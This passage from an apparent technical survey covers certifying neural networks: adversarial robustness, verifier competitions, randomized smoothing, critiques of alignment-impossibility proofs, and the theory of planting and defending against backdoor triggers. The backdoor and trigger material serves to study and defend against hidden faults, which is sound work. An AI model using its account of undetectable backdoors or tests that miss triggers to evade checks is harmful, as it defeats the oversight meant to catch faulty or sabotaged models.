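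The definition partly covers violations that ordinary users hit by chance. If ordinary inputs cause violations with probability p, an adversary who can generate ordinary inputs and recognize a violation needs only about 1/p tries to find one. If such an adversary has at most a 5% chance of success in a million tries, p is at most about 5 in 100 million. But a system that handles a billion inputs a day could still produce 50 violations a day, and the bound on p may not hold if the adversary can't generate ordinary inputs. A developer should therefore also certify a rate property for ordinary use.

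Computing power also grows. If attackers' power doubles every two years, a safety margin of 2^40 lasts 80 years. If it doubles every six months, the margin lasts 20 years. A better algorithm could suddenly eliminate the margin. A certificate that holds only against a bounded adversary therefore needs an expiry date, unlike a certificate that no violation exists.

In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove that every learnable classification task has either one attack that fools all much weaker defenders or one defense that withstands all much weaker attackers. "Much weaker" means having less than roughly the square root of the other side's computing resources. If a task has such a defense, a defender with resources of 10^20 is guaranteed protection only against attackers with less than 10^10, ignoring constants. The result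 assumes that the attacker may submit any input, however different from normal ones, and that the defender may flag suspicious inputs.

The objection about insiders is harder to answer, because a limit on computing time doesn't constrain someone who already knows the secret. In a simplified version of Garg and colleagues' task, one secret key signs all the data, and whoever holds it can sign an altered input without any search. In the final version, each example has its own key, which the person who created the example could have kept. Similarly, the programmer who hid a bad string behind a hash already knows the string. The claim therefore has to specify what the adversary knows, and a tester can rarely check what an insider has kept.

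### Detecting altered inputs

Many researchers have tried to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly, assuming that detection is easier. Tramèr proves that it is not much easier if computing time doesn't matter. Suppose a detector labels an original picture correctly and, for every version within distance ε, either gives the right label or rejects it. We can turn this detector into a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2.

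Given a possibly altered picture, the classifier runs the detector and uses the detector's label if it gives one. If the detector rejects the picture, the classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and uses the detector's label for that picture. The search must succeed, because the original picture is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any picture the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so its label is right.

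Conversely, a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2 can be used to build a detector for changes of up to ε. The detector rejects any picture that has a differently labeled picture within ε/2. If an attacker changes a picture by up to ε, the point halfway between the original and the altered picture is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels the halfway point correctly because it is close enough to the original, so if the altered picture's label is wrong, the two labels differ and the detector rejects the altered picture.

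Because neither construction needs new training data, lower bounds on data, such as Schmidt and colleagues', also apply to detectors at twice the distance. Computational hardness results do not carry over, because both constructions require a search that is intractable for a typical neural network. A fast detector for the task with the secret directions would therefore give only a slow robust classifier, and no one disputes that a slow one exists.

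Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims for 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One detector for CIFAR-10 supposedly handled 75% of pictures correctly under changes of straight-line length 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at length 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. None of the papers reported such a breakthrough. Most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, not attacks designed to evade them, and other researchers later broke a number of them.

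The implied classifiers are slow, so all 12 claims could in principle be true. Tramèr argues that this is unlikely because nobody knows how to use extra computing time to make image classifiers more robust. Certified defenses, which come with a proof for each picture, fit the theorem well. The best certified classifier he lists had 39% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at ε = 8/255.

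The theorem doesn't apply to Gluch and colleagues' model, where an attack can be impossible to detect in feasible time. In one of their tasks, an input contains a public key, a bit, and an encryption of that bit. The correct label is the bit that was encrypted. The attacker replaces the unencrypted bit with a random one. If the encryption is secure, no fast defender can tell these inputs from normal ones or label them better than chance.

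### Which explanation fits real networks

A shortage of data has the most direct support as the reason image classifiers are hard to make robust. The standard defense, *adversarial training*, repeatedly searches for a damaging change to each training picture and adjusts the network to label the changed picture correctly. When Schmidt and colleagues trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, it withstood the attack on essentially all the training pictures but on only 47% of new ones, compared with about 87% accuracy on new pictures that weren't attacked. If computation were the obstacle, we would expect the training to fail on the training pictures as well.

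Extra data also helps in practice, and much of it doesn't need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split robust error into a part that measures accuracy and a part that measures whether predictions stay the same under small input changes. The second part doesn't depend on the correct labels, so a learner can reduce it with unlabeled images. Training this way improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that more data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models in some settings.

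Better training algorithms have also improved robustness. According to Tramèr's figures, by 2021 the best classifier trained on CIFAR-10 without outside data withstood a strong attack with ε = 10/255 on 59% of images, up from 47% in 2018 for a smaller change of 8/255. Some of the earlier failure was therefore due to the training method rather than the amount of data.

The evidence for computational explanations is weaker. Nobody has shown that learning a robust classifier is intractable for a natural task. Computational hardness also does not seem to protect ordinary image classifiers from attackers, since standard attacks easily find small input changes that cause misclassification.

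Computing time may matter more for language models, which can reason about an input before they answer. Gluch and colleagues construct a task with many valid answers per question. Under cryptographic assumptions, any fixed model of limited size is vulnerable to attack on this task, but a defender that does extra computation after seeing the question is not. The defender in their proof doesn't reuse the trained model, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to models that reason for longer.

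The experiments they cite had mixed results. Zaremba and colleagues reported in 2025 that more reasoning time made models more robust to many kinds of attack, though not when the attacker could shorten or divert the reasoning. Wu and colleagues found that more reasoning can make models less robust if the attacker sees the reasoning. In 2026, McDonald and colleagues found that extra computation helps mainly when training has already made the model robust to the kind of input under attack. If that holds generally, longer reasoning adds to the robustness a model gets from training but can't replace it.

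## Verifying a neural network from its weights

An attack on an image classifier may fail to find a damaging change to a picture even when one exists. A *verifier* is a program that tries to determine from the network's weights whether such a change exists, and the only resource it consumes is computation.

Suppose a network classifies a picture x correctly. An attacker who can change each pixel value by at most ε can reach any picture in a box around x. The network computes a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest score. For each wrong class, the *margin* is the right class's score minus the wrong class's score. The verifier has to show that every margin is positive everywhere in the box, which is a universal property.

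Most networks that verifiers handle consist largely of *ReLU* neurons. A ReLU neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If we knew which neurons were "on" (positive) and which were "off", every margin would be a linear function of the picture, and a linear-programming algorithm could find its lowest value quickly. But n neurons can have up to 2^n on-off patterns.

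### Why finding a violation is NP-hard

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether any input in a box makes a ReLU network violate a given property is NP-complete. The problem is hard because a network can encode a 3-SAT formula so that every violation is a satisfying assignment. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test networks of this kind, which the annual contest's organizers use to catch faulty verifiers.

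In one such encoding, the network has an input between 0 and 1 for each variable. For the clause "x1 or not-x4 or x7", one neuron computes

ReLU(1 − x1 − (1 − x4) − x7)

If every input is 0 or 1, this neuron outputs 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. The network's first output adds up the neurons for all the clauses, so it is zero exactly when the inputs satisfy the formula. Fractional inputs can also make this output zero, for example when every variable is ½. The network therefore has a second output, which adds up x_i − ReLU(2x_i − 1) for all the variables. Each term is 0 if x_i is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The safety property is that the two outputs are never both zero, so a violation exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

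A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly. Certifying a network that encodes an unsatisfiable formula means proving that the formula is unsatisfiable. The contest included 100 networks that encode random formulas, with 2 to 100 variables and one to five clauses per variable. Four of the 13 competing verifiers answered correctly on all 100, with about 100 seconds allowed per network. We can't infer from NP-hardness at what size the problem becomes difficult in practice.

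### Bounding and splitting

Verifiers avoid checking every on-off pattern by calculating lower bounds on the margin. Suppose a network has one input x between −2 and 2 and two neurons, h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(x + 1), and its margin is

m = 1.2 + 2h1 − h2

The crudest method bounds each neuron separately. Since h1 is at least 0 and h2 is at most 3, m is at least 1.2 − 3 = −1.8. This bound is too low to prove the property because it assumes both that h1 is 0, which requires x ≤ 0, and that h2 is 3, which requires x = 2.

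A better method encloses each neuron between straight lines, so that the bounds still depend on x. Over this range, h2 is never above the line ¾(x + 2), and h1 is never below the line αx for any slope α between 0 and 1. Substituting these lines gives

m ≥ 1.2 + 2αx − ¾(x + 2) = −0.3 + (2α − ¾)x

With α = 0, the lowest value is again −1.8. The best choice, α = 3/8, cancels x and gives −0.3, which is much closer but still negative.

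The verifier then splits the problem by whether the first neuron is on. If x ≤ 0, then h1 = 0 and h2 is at most 1, so m ≥ 0.2. If x ≥ 0, both neurons are on, so m = 1.2 + 2x − (x + 1) = 0.2 + x, which is at least 0.2. The margin is positive in both cases, which proves the property.

*Branch and bound* repeats this on large networks. If the bound for a case is positive, the verifier discards the case. Otherwise it splits the case on another neuron, and it usually also runs an attack to look for a real violation. In the worst case it has to examine all 2^n patterns. But a neuron that is always on or always off within the box never needs splitting, and one positive bound can eliminate a huge number of patterns.

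The work of verification therefore depends on how a network computes its outputs as well as on the outputs themselves. One benchmark in the contest comes from a program that rewrites a network to compute the same function with more neurons that can be either on or off for inputs in the box. The rewrite doesn't change whether the property holds, but it makes the property harder to verify.

The winner of the 2026 contest, α,β-CROWN, combines these techniques. It adjusts the slopes of its lines by gradient ascent, builds the splits into its bounds, and processes many cases at once on a graphics processor. SuperSimple, which Ladner and colleagues included as a baseline, runs an attack and calculates similar bounds but never splits. It proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Splitting probably explains much of this difference, though SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor.

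### Results from the 2026 contest

The main track had 3,373 problems, each with its own time limit. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, by proving the property or finding a violation. Its results on some of the benchmarks, as Ladner and colleagues report them, were:

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 5 inputs | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
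| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The collision-avoidance networks show how much verifiers have improved. When researchers first verified them, some of the problems took days and others never finished.

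The number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. The largest network was fully solved, but some of its boxes let only a single pixel change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet the winner failed on more than a third of their problems. Transformers contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLU. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but this result needs confirmation because the next-best entry proved only 123 and ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. The designers had also removed the pictures for which an attack could find a violation, so a faulty verifier could easily go unnoticed.

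The overall figure of 94% also depends on which problems people submit. Some proposers removed easy problems, and others deliberately included ones that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 benchmarks in the main track in 2025. The track grew to 24 in 2026, so the success rates of the two years aren't comparable.

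A test on complete sets of pictures is more informative. For one of the benchmarks, Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method that makes networks easier to verify, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. The verifier ran out of time on 5% of the 60,000 problems. For one CIFAR-10 classifier with ε = 8/255, it proved the property for 35.5% of the pictures and left 1.3% undecided, so the robust error is between 63.2% and 64.5%. For a wider network with ε = 2/255, it left 14.3% undecided, so the robust error is between 25.4% and 39.7%.

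### How far to trust a verifier's proof

A verifier that reports no violation usually provides nothing others can check, so they have to trust its code. In the 2026 contest, eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid violation. The winner did so once, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, never did, even though its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

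A clean record in the contest is limited evidence that a verifier is correct. If two verifiers disagree, the organizers accept a claimed violation only if they can confirm it. A false proof therefore goes unnoticed when no other entry finds the violation and nobody knows the right answer in advance. Some benchmarks address this by including violations that their designers hid from standard attacks. On one such set of 60 problems, the verifier NeuralSAT received eight penalties. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every verifier to output a proof that another program can check.

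Many verifiers model the network in exact real arithmetic, but a computer runs it with rounded numbers. If the margin is extremely close to zero, the exact network may satisfy the property while the rounded one violates it.

Even a correct proof covers only the box and the network the verifier received. The sentence filters in the table are meant to recognize, for instance, when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers. The designers reworded every sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box that contained all the versions. α,β-CROWN proved that the filter was right throughout 418 of these boxes and found violations in the other 662. But a new rewording may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply, and a violation inside the box may not correspond to any sentence a person could type.

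### Averaging over random noise

*Randomized smoothing* avoids the search by replacing the original network f with a smoothed classifier g. For a given picture, g outputs the class that f is most likely to choose after independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ is added to each number in the picture.

Suppose f assigns a noisy copy of x to class A with probability p > 1/2, and an attacker shifts x by a Euclidean distance r. To certify that g still outputs A, we need to know how far this probability can fall.

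The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, gives the worst case. Among all sets of pictures with probability p under noise centered on x, the set whose probability falls the most when the center moves is a half-space with a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. The worst-case f therefore outputs A for every picture on the near side of the boundary and another class for every picture beyond it.

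Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is less than t, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. Since the near side has probability p, the boundary must be at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the shift, the distance is σΦ⁻¹(p) − r, and the probability of class A has fallen to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

This probability exceeds one half when r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other f with the same p returns A with at least this probability after the same shift, so g outputs A for every shift shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p).

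Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, but the tester can estimate it by running f on random noisy copies. If p_low is a lower confidence bound on p, the certified radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_low)

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published this method in 2019. It turns a universal property of g into a rate property of f, which the tester can certify by sampling.

At best, all the noisy copies agree, and the bound then comes from the same calculation as for a run of clean tests. With 100,000 copies and a 0.001 chance of being wrong, p_low is the number whose 100,000th power is 0.001, or about 1 − 6.9/100,000 = 0.99993. Its inverse normal value is 3.8, so the radius is about 3.8σ. A million agreeing copies raise it only to about 4.35σ. Doubling the original radius to 7.6σ would take about 5 × 10^14 copies.

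More noise also increases the radius, but only if f can still classify the picture correctly. If f classifies only 90% of the noisy copies correctly, the radius is less than 1.3σ no matter how many copies the tester runs. Developers therefore usually train f on noisy pictures, and they have to accept more mistakes to get a larger radius.

### What smoothing gives up

The certificate applies to g and gives almost no information about violations of f. There may be pictures very close to x on which f fails, but if noise almost never produces them, they have no noticeable effect on the vote. The certificate therefore protects users only if the developer deploys g instead of f.

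Deploying g takes a lot of computation, because each prediction requires many runs of f. The deployed system also estimates the vote from a finite sample, so it can occasionally return the wrong class when the vote is close. The certificate can also be wrong. If a tester certifies 10,000 pictures at an error level of 0.001, up to about ten of the certificates may be false on average. A verifier's proof can be wrong only because of bugs or rounding errors.

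The permitted changes also differ, because the radius limits the straight-line distance, while the earlier property let every number change by up to ε. To cover all of those changes, the radius must be at least ε√d for a picture with d numbers. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 copies that all agree, the radius is about 0.95. That covers an ε of about 4.4/255 for a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 numbers, but only about 0.6/255 for a picture of the size that VGG-16 takes, which has 150,528.

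In return, smoothing works for networks of any size and design, and the tester doesn't need the weights. Smoothing requires a fixed number of runs of the network instead of a search that may take exponentially long. The tester chooses the noise distribution, so the samples don't require new data from the world.

### Does hardness rule out verifying alignment?

Yao's *The Alignment Trap* (2025) and Agarwal's *No Certificate for Alignment* (2026) are among recent papers that infer from the hardness of network verification that nobody can verify that an AI system is "aligned", meaning roughly that it behaves as people intend. Both are preprints with no journal or conference acceptance listed. Yao acknowledges using language models to develop the proofs and says that a formal check of the main theorems is still in progress.

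Yao's main theorem on verification is that deciding whether a system is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. The proof uses a logical formula with m variables to construct a system that acts safely on an input exactly when the formula is true for that input. The system is perfectly safe if and only if the formula is true for all 2^m inputs, and deciding that is a standard coNP-complete problem. If the formula is false for even one input, the system is unsafe on at least a 2^−m share of its inputs, so the problem is also hard for any tolerated error rate below 2^−m.

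This part of the argument is sound, but Yao is wrong to claim that a tolerance of 10^−9 "falls squarely within this intractable region" for any sufficiently complex system. The proof covers only tolerances below 2^−m, and 10^−9 is below 2^−m only if m is at most 29. A computer can then check every input, since there are at most 540 million. For larger m, deciding exactly which side of 10^−9 a rate falls on may still be hard, but this proof doesn't show that it is. Even so, three billion random tests without a failure would certify a rate below 10^−9 with 95% confidence, however large m is.

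Yao also claims to prove that robustly safe ReLU networks have zero volume in the space of all possible weights, so that training would almost never find one. The two-neuron network above is a counterexample. It has seven weights and constants, and its margin is at least 0.2. Changing each of the seven by up to 0.01 lowers the margin by less than 0.16, so every network in that seven-dimensional box is safe, and the box has positive volume. Yao's proof assumes that a tiny change in the weights can always push a network across the safety limit, which is false for any network with a positive margin. A later theorem, that no finite dataset can guarantee safety, relies on the false zero-volume claim.

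Yao answers the objection that the worst case may be unrepresentative by arguing that a capable system searches for edge cases, so its deployment effectively becomes a worst case. This is a good reason to demand safety on every input, but the coNP-completeness theorem is about the worst case over *networks*, and a developer needs a proof for only one network. The worst case over networks becomes relevant if somebody may have built the network to hide a violation.

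Agarwal's argument is more careful. It concerns three requirements for a verification procedure:

- Soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- Completeness: it certifies every aligned system.
- Tractability: it always finishes in polynomial time.

Agarwal claims that any two of these are achievable together, but not all three. One theorem is that a sound and complete procedure can't be tractable. For ReLU networks, this follows from the result of Katz and colleagues if P and NP differ. For systems that can run any program with unlimited memory, it follows from Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide any nontrivial property of what arbitrary programs compute. Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models aren't in the second group, because they have a fixed context window and limited numerical precision.

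This theorem applies to a single procedure that must handle every network. It leaves open how often a sound and fast procedure will succeed on the networks people build. The best verifier in the contest was incomplete within the time limits, giving up on 6% of the problems, but it was still useful.

The other theorem is that a sound and tractable procedure can't be complete. Agarwal argues that a fast procedure can query a system on only finitely many inputs, so some aligned system and some misaligned one will answer every query identically, and the procedure must treat them alike. That is true of a black-box tester, but Agarwal defines a verification procedure as one that receives the system itself. A procedure that reads the weights can distinguish two systems that agree on every query.

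The problem appears in Agarwal's own example, in which a system outputs 1 for inputs above a threshold θ and 0 otherwise, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A procedure that can read θ only has to compare it with 0.05, so the procedure is sound, complete and fast. Even a black-box tester needs only one query, at 0.05, to tell Agarwal's aligned system (θ = 0.04) from the misaligned one (θ = 0.06).

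If P equaled NP, this theorem would fail for procedures that read the weights, although Agarwal says it would still hold. Some polynomial-time algorithm would then correctly decide whether any ReLU network had a violation in a box, and it would meet all three requirements. A proof that no such algorithm exists would therefore also prove that P and NP differ.

To support the theory, Agarwal trained a network with 32 hidden neurons and tried to prove that its output stayed above 0.5 throughout a square of inputs. The proof succeeded for smaller squares covering up to 49% of the area and failed for those covering 64% or more. But Agarwal used the crude method that bounds each neuron separately, which gave −1.8 in the two-neuron example, whereas verifiers that split cases routinely handle networks with 300 neurons. The property may also be false for the full square, since the network was only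 95% accurate on a grid of test points.

The more serious obstacles for large language models are size and specification. A fixed context window makes the set of inputs finite, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) there are 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. No network in the contest remotely resembled a large language model. A verifier also needs the property as a precise condition on inputs and outputs, and nobody knows how to write "gives no harmful advice" in that form. Agarwal recommends that developers state which inputs a safety claim covers, and suspects that making sure these inputs match real use will be harder than verification.

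## Ruling out hidden triggers

A developer can train a network to be easy to verify, but somebody who wants to hide a violation can train one to be hard to verify. Ordinary training can also leave rare, unintended faults. A *trigger* is a rare input on which a model departs from its usual behaviour, like the one bad string in the 128-bit program.

Before anyone uses a model, a defender can try to certify that it has no trigger, which is a claim about every possible input. Alternatively, the defender can wait until an input arrives and judge only whether that input is a trigger. This avoids searching the whole input space for a trigger, but the defender has to decide while the system is running.

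### Certificates made of examples

Suppose a tester knows how a model should behave and can observe only its outputs. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) studies how many examples the tester needs to be certain that the model is correct on every input. The number depends on which other functions the model might be computing.

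Let f be the intended function and H the class of functions that the model might compute. A set of inputs is a *certificate* for f if every function in H that agrees with f on this set also agrees with f on all other inputs. The *certificate size* is the number of inputs in the smallest certificate. It is the number of tests needed when the tester picks the best possible inputs. Choosing each test after seeing the previous result wouldn't reduce this number, because a correct model always gives the expected answers.

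For example, let H contain the function that returns "no" on every 128-bit string, along with every function that returns "yes" on exactly one string. If f returns "yes" on one string, testing that string is enough to certify f, because no other function in H returns "yes" there. If f returns "no" on every string, the certificate must contain all 2^128 strings, which makes this function the hardest in H to certify.

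Back de Luca and Fountoulakis call the general rule the *disjoint-disagreement principle*. Suppose H contains N functions that each disagree with f on at least one input, and no two of them disagree with f on the same input. Then every certificate for f contains at least N inputs.

This holds because a test rules out only the functions that are wrong on the tested input, which is at most one of the N. After fewer than N tests, at least one of the N functions remains. It has passed every test but isn't f, so the tests don't form a certificate.

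The obstacle here is the number of observations, as it was for the black-box tester of the 128-bit program. The proof does not depend on computing time. With noisy parity and audits over many groups, a few thousand observations were enough to determine the answer, and the difficulty was in searching for it.

### One spare gate

A *threshold circuit* is built from gates that each output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Its depth is the largest number of gates on any path from an input to the output. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis consider any function of n bits that a threshold circuit with s gates and depth at least 2 can compute. They prove that if the model could be any threshold circuit of the same depth with s + 1 gates, the certificate must contain all 2^n inputs.

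For each input, the larger class contains a circuit that is wrong only on that input. The circuit's extra gate outputs 1 on that input and 0 on all others, and it feeds into the final gate with enough weight to override everything else. There are 2^n such circuits, and no two are wrong on the same input, so the result follows from the disjoint-disagreement principle.

Allowing for the extra gate can make a small certificate very large. For example, a circuit with two gates can compute the function that outputs "yes" when exactly one of the n bits is 1 or when all of them are. If the model can't have more than two gates, the smallest certificate has n(n − 1)/2 + 2n + 2 inputs, which is 862 for n = 40. If the model might have three gates, the tester must try all 2^n inputs, or about 1.1 trillion for n = 40.

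Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove a similar theorem for an idealized version of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer has *attention heads*, which let each position in the input use information from other positions. They enlarge the architecture by one attention head in the last layer and six coordinates in the vector that carries information from layer to layer. Certifying any function that the original architecture can compute then requires all 2^n inputs, as in the earlier theorem.

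Real networks have far more spare capacity than this, so knowing a network's architecture does little to reduce the number of tests. But these bounds apply to a tester who knows only the architecture. A tester who can inspect a three-gate circuit will notice the extra gate. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis acknowledge that training may also make most functions in the class very unlikely.

### Allowing some mistakes

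Allowing the model a small, fixed number of mistakes doesn't help the tester much. In the 40-bit example with one spare gate, a tester who allows up to 1,000 mistakes still needs at least 2^29 examples, or about 540 million. In general, if the number of permitted mistakes grows only polynomially with n, the certificate size still grows exponentially.

If "a few" means a fixed fraction ε of all inputs, the required number of examples falls to the order of log|H|/ε, which is polynomial in n for the circuits and transformers in these theorems. But when ε is 1 in 1,000, a certified model with 40-bit inputs may still be wrong on about 1.1 billion of them.

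### Networks trained to check addition

To see whether ordinary training produces faults like these, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained small transformers to recognize correct sums. Each input contains two n-bit numbers and a proposed sum, and the network should accept only if the sum is right. They trained 150 networks, each with about 205,000 parameters, for each of n = 8, 10 and 12. During training, the networks also received the correct carries and intermediate sums.

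Each network had to pass two checks without an error, one on pairs of numbers from the training data and one on pairs reserved for validation. For every pair, the check included the correct sum and every version of it with one bit flipped. With 10-bit numbers, each check had 240,000 examples. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis then tested the networks on the quarter of all pairs they had held out.

| Length of the numbers | Held-out examples | Networks with errors, out of 150 | Median errors in those networks |
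|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 163,840 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 bits | 3,145,728 | 10 | 5 |
| 12 bits | 58,720,256 | 44 | 15.5 |

These errors are consistent with the clean checks. If we treat the 240,000 validation examples as independent, the rule of three supports an error rate below 1 in 80,000. The worst 10-bit network was wrong on 29 held-out examples, or about 1 in 108,000. The checks were good evidence of a low error rate, but they couldn't show that a network had learned to add.

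Different networks mostly made different mistakes. No two of the ten faulty 10-bit networks were wrong on the same held-out example, and the same was true within a group of 40 of the 44 faulty 12-bit networks. Ten examples would be enough to expose all ten 10-bit networks if the errors were already known, but a random sample of the held-out set would need 3,010,601 examples, almost 96% of the set, for a 95% chance of exposing them all. One network had only a single error, so a random sample must contain 95% of the set to have a 95% chance of exposing that network alone.

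The errors were concentrated in certain kinds of examples, which a tester could exploit. For 10-bit numbers, 90% of the examples on which at least one network failed were either correct sums or sums with one of the three highest bits flipped, though these two kinds make up only a third of the held-out set. But for 12-bit numbers, they accounted for 80% of the failed examples, and one faulty network made no errors on either kind.

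The experiment shows that networks can pass hundreds of thousands of tests and still have a few bad inputs, even if nobody planted a trigger. It is weaker evidence that certifying trained networks takes exponentially many examples. Three lengths are too few to establish a trend, as Back de Luca and Fountoulakis point out, and errors that don't overlap in the held-out set might overlap elsewhere.

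### A game about one input

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient test can tell some backdoored models from clean ones, even with access to the weights as well as examples. But a backdoored model does no harm until it receives a trigger, so a defender could check each input as it arrives.

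Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turn this into a game between an attacker and a defender. They worked on it at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment. The game uses a class of yes-or-no functions and a small number ε:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses an input distribution and an original function f from the class.
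2. The game draws a trigger x* at random from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function f* from the class. It must differ from f on x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs from the distribution.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

The defender gets a full description of the function and can draw more inputs from the distribution. A class is *ε-defendable* with confidence 1 − δ if some defender strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with 1/2 for guessing.

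An attacker who could choose the trigger would usually win too easily. The attacker could take any two functions that agree almost everywhere and choose an input on which they differ. Nothing would distinguish the original function from the altered one.

The order of the steps also matters. One example is the class of functions that answer "yes" on exactly one 128-bit string, with uniformly random inputs. If the attacker saw the trigger before choosing f, they could choose an f that answers "yes" on the trigger and an f* that answers "yes" on some other random string instead, so that f* removes the exception at the trigger rather than adding one. The defender would always receive a function with one random exception and an unrelated random input, so no strategy could do better than guessing at random.

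In the actual game, the attacker has to choose f first. The trigger is then almost certainly a string on which f outputs "no", so f* must output "yes" there. The defender wins almost every time by raising the alarm when the function outputs "yes" on the given input.

### Learning the original function by voting

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the result depends mostly on the VC dimension d of the class, which is the size of the largest set of points the class can label in every possible way. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best strategy's chance of failure is at least (d − 1)ε/2, capped at the 50% failure rate of guessing, and at most 15dε. With d = 100 and ε = 10^−5, that chance is between about 0.05% and 1.5%. The defence therefore works well when ε is small compared with 1/d.

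The defender tries to predict the original function's output on the given input. To do this, the defender draws a small random sample, labels it with the function at hand, and uses a learning method to predict the given input's label. If the prediction differs from the output of the function at hand, the input is probably a trigger.

This can work even when the function has been altered, because a small sample probably contains none of the inputs on which f and f* differ. The learning method then receives exactly the labels that f would have given. A larger sample makes the prediction more accurate but is also more likely to include an altered label.

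Christiano and colleagues choose a sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs, or 20,000 in the example. The sample has at most a 20% chance of containing an altered label. If no label is altered, the best-known method for such predictions is wrong on at most d/20,000 of random inputs, or 0.5%.

A 20% risk is too high, so the defender repeats the procedure with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. With 2,000 votes, the chance that altered labels affect a quarter of them is at most e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000. Voting is less effective against the other source of error, because every vote concerns the same input. If that input is unusual, the learning method may get it wrong most of the time. Allowing for this, the chance of failure is at most about 1% when the function is the original and 2% when it is altered, which average to the 1.5% above.

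No strategy can do much better against every attacker. The attacker can take d points that the class can label in every possible way, give d − 1 of them probability ε each, and put the remaining probability on the last point. The attacker then labels the d − 1 rare points at random and, if the trigger is one of them, flips its label. A random label is still random after it is flipped, so the defender can only guess on those points.

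In another strategy, the defender picks a random function from the class, strongly favouring those that rarely disagree with the given one, and compares the two functions' answers on the given input. This avoids learning a function from scratch. If the random choice is weighted suitably, the chance of failure is larger than in the voting strategy only by a constant factor times about log(1/(dε)). Christiano and colleagues hope that small random changes to a network's weights could approximate this method with much less computation.

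### When the defender has to be fast

The prediction method in the voting strategy takes exponential time. But if a class has an efficient PAC learner, the defender can use that instead, and the whole strategy runs in polynomial time. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable, provided that ε is smaller than the inverse of some fixed polynomial.

For polynomial-size circuits, by contrast, Christiano and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even if f and f* differ only on the trigger. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that efficient *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible. Such obfuscation rewrites programs so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two programs with the same behaviour the rewritten version came from. Researchers showed in 2021 how to do this under well-studied assumptions.

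This is another statistical-computational gap. Suppose the inputs have 128 bits and the class has a VC dimension d of one million. If inputs are uniformly random and f and f* differ only on the trigger, then ε is 2^−128, and by the 15dε bound the unlimited defender fails with probability below 10^−31. The defender has all the information it needs, since it is given the complete circuit and the trigger, but for large enough inputs a fast defender still can't use that information.

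Being able to query a suspect model can make defence easier than learning. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) studies how to repair a suspect model without first finding out whether anyone has altered it. It gives the example of parities, which seem infeasible to learn from noisy random examples, but which a defender can quickly recover by querying a mostly correct program, as in the argument about improper learners. This advantage disappears if the method has to work for every input distribution, because Feldman proved in 2009 that queries don't help with agnostic learning in that case.

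### A fast defence for decision trees

A *decision tree* checks one input bit at a time, and the bit's value leads to another check or to a leaf with the final label. Christiano and colleagues found a defence for decision trees that needs no samples and takes about as long as running the tree once. It works for uniformly random inputs and flags any input that reaches a leaf that is too deep.

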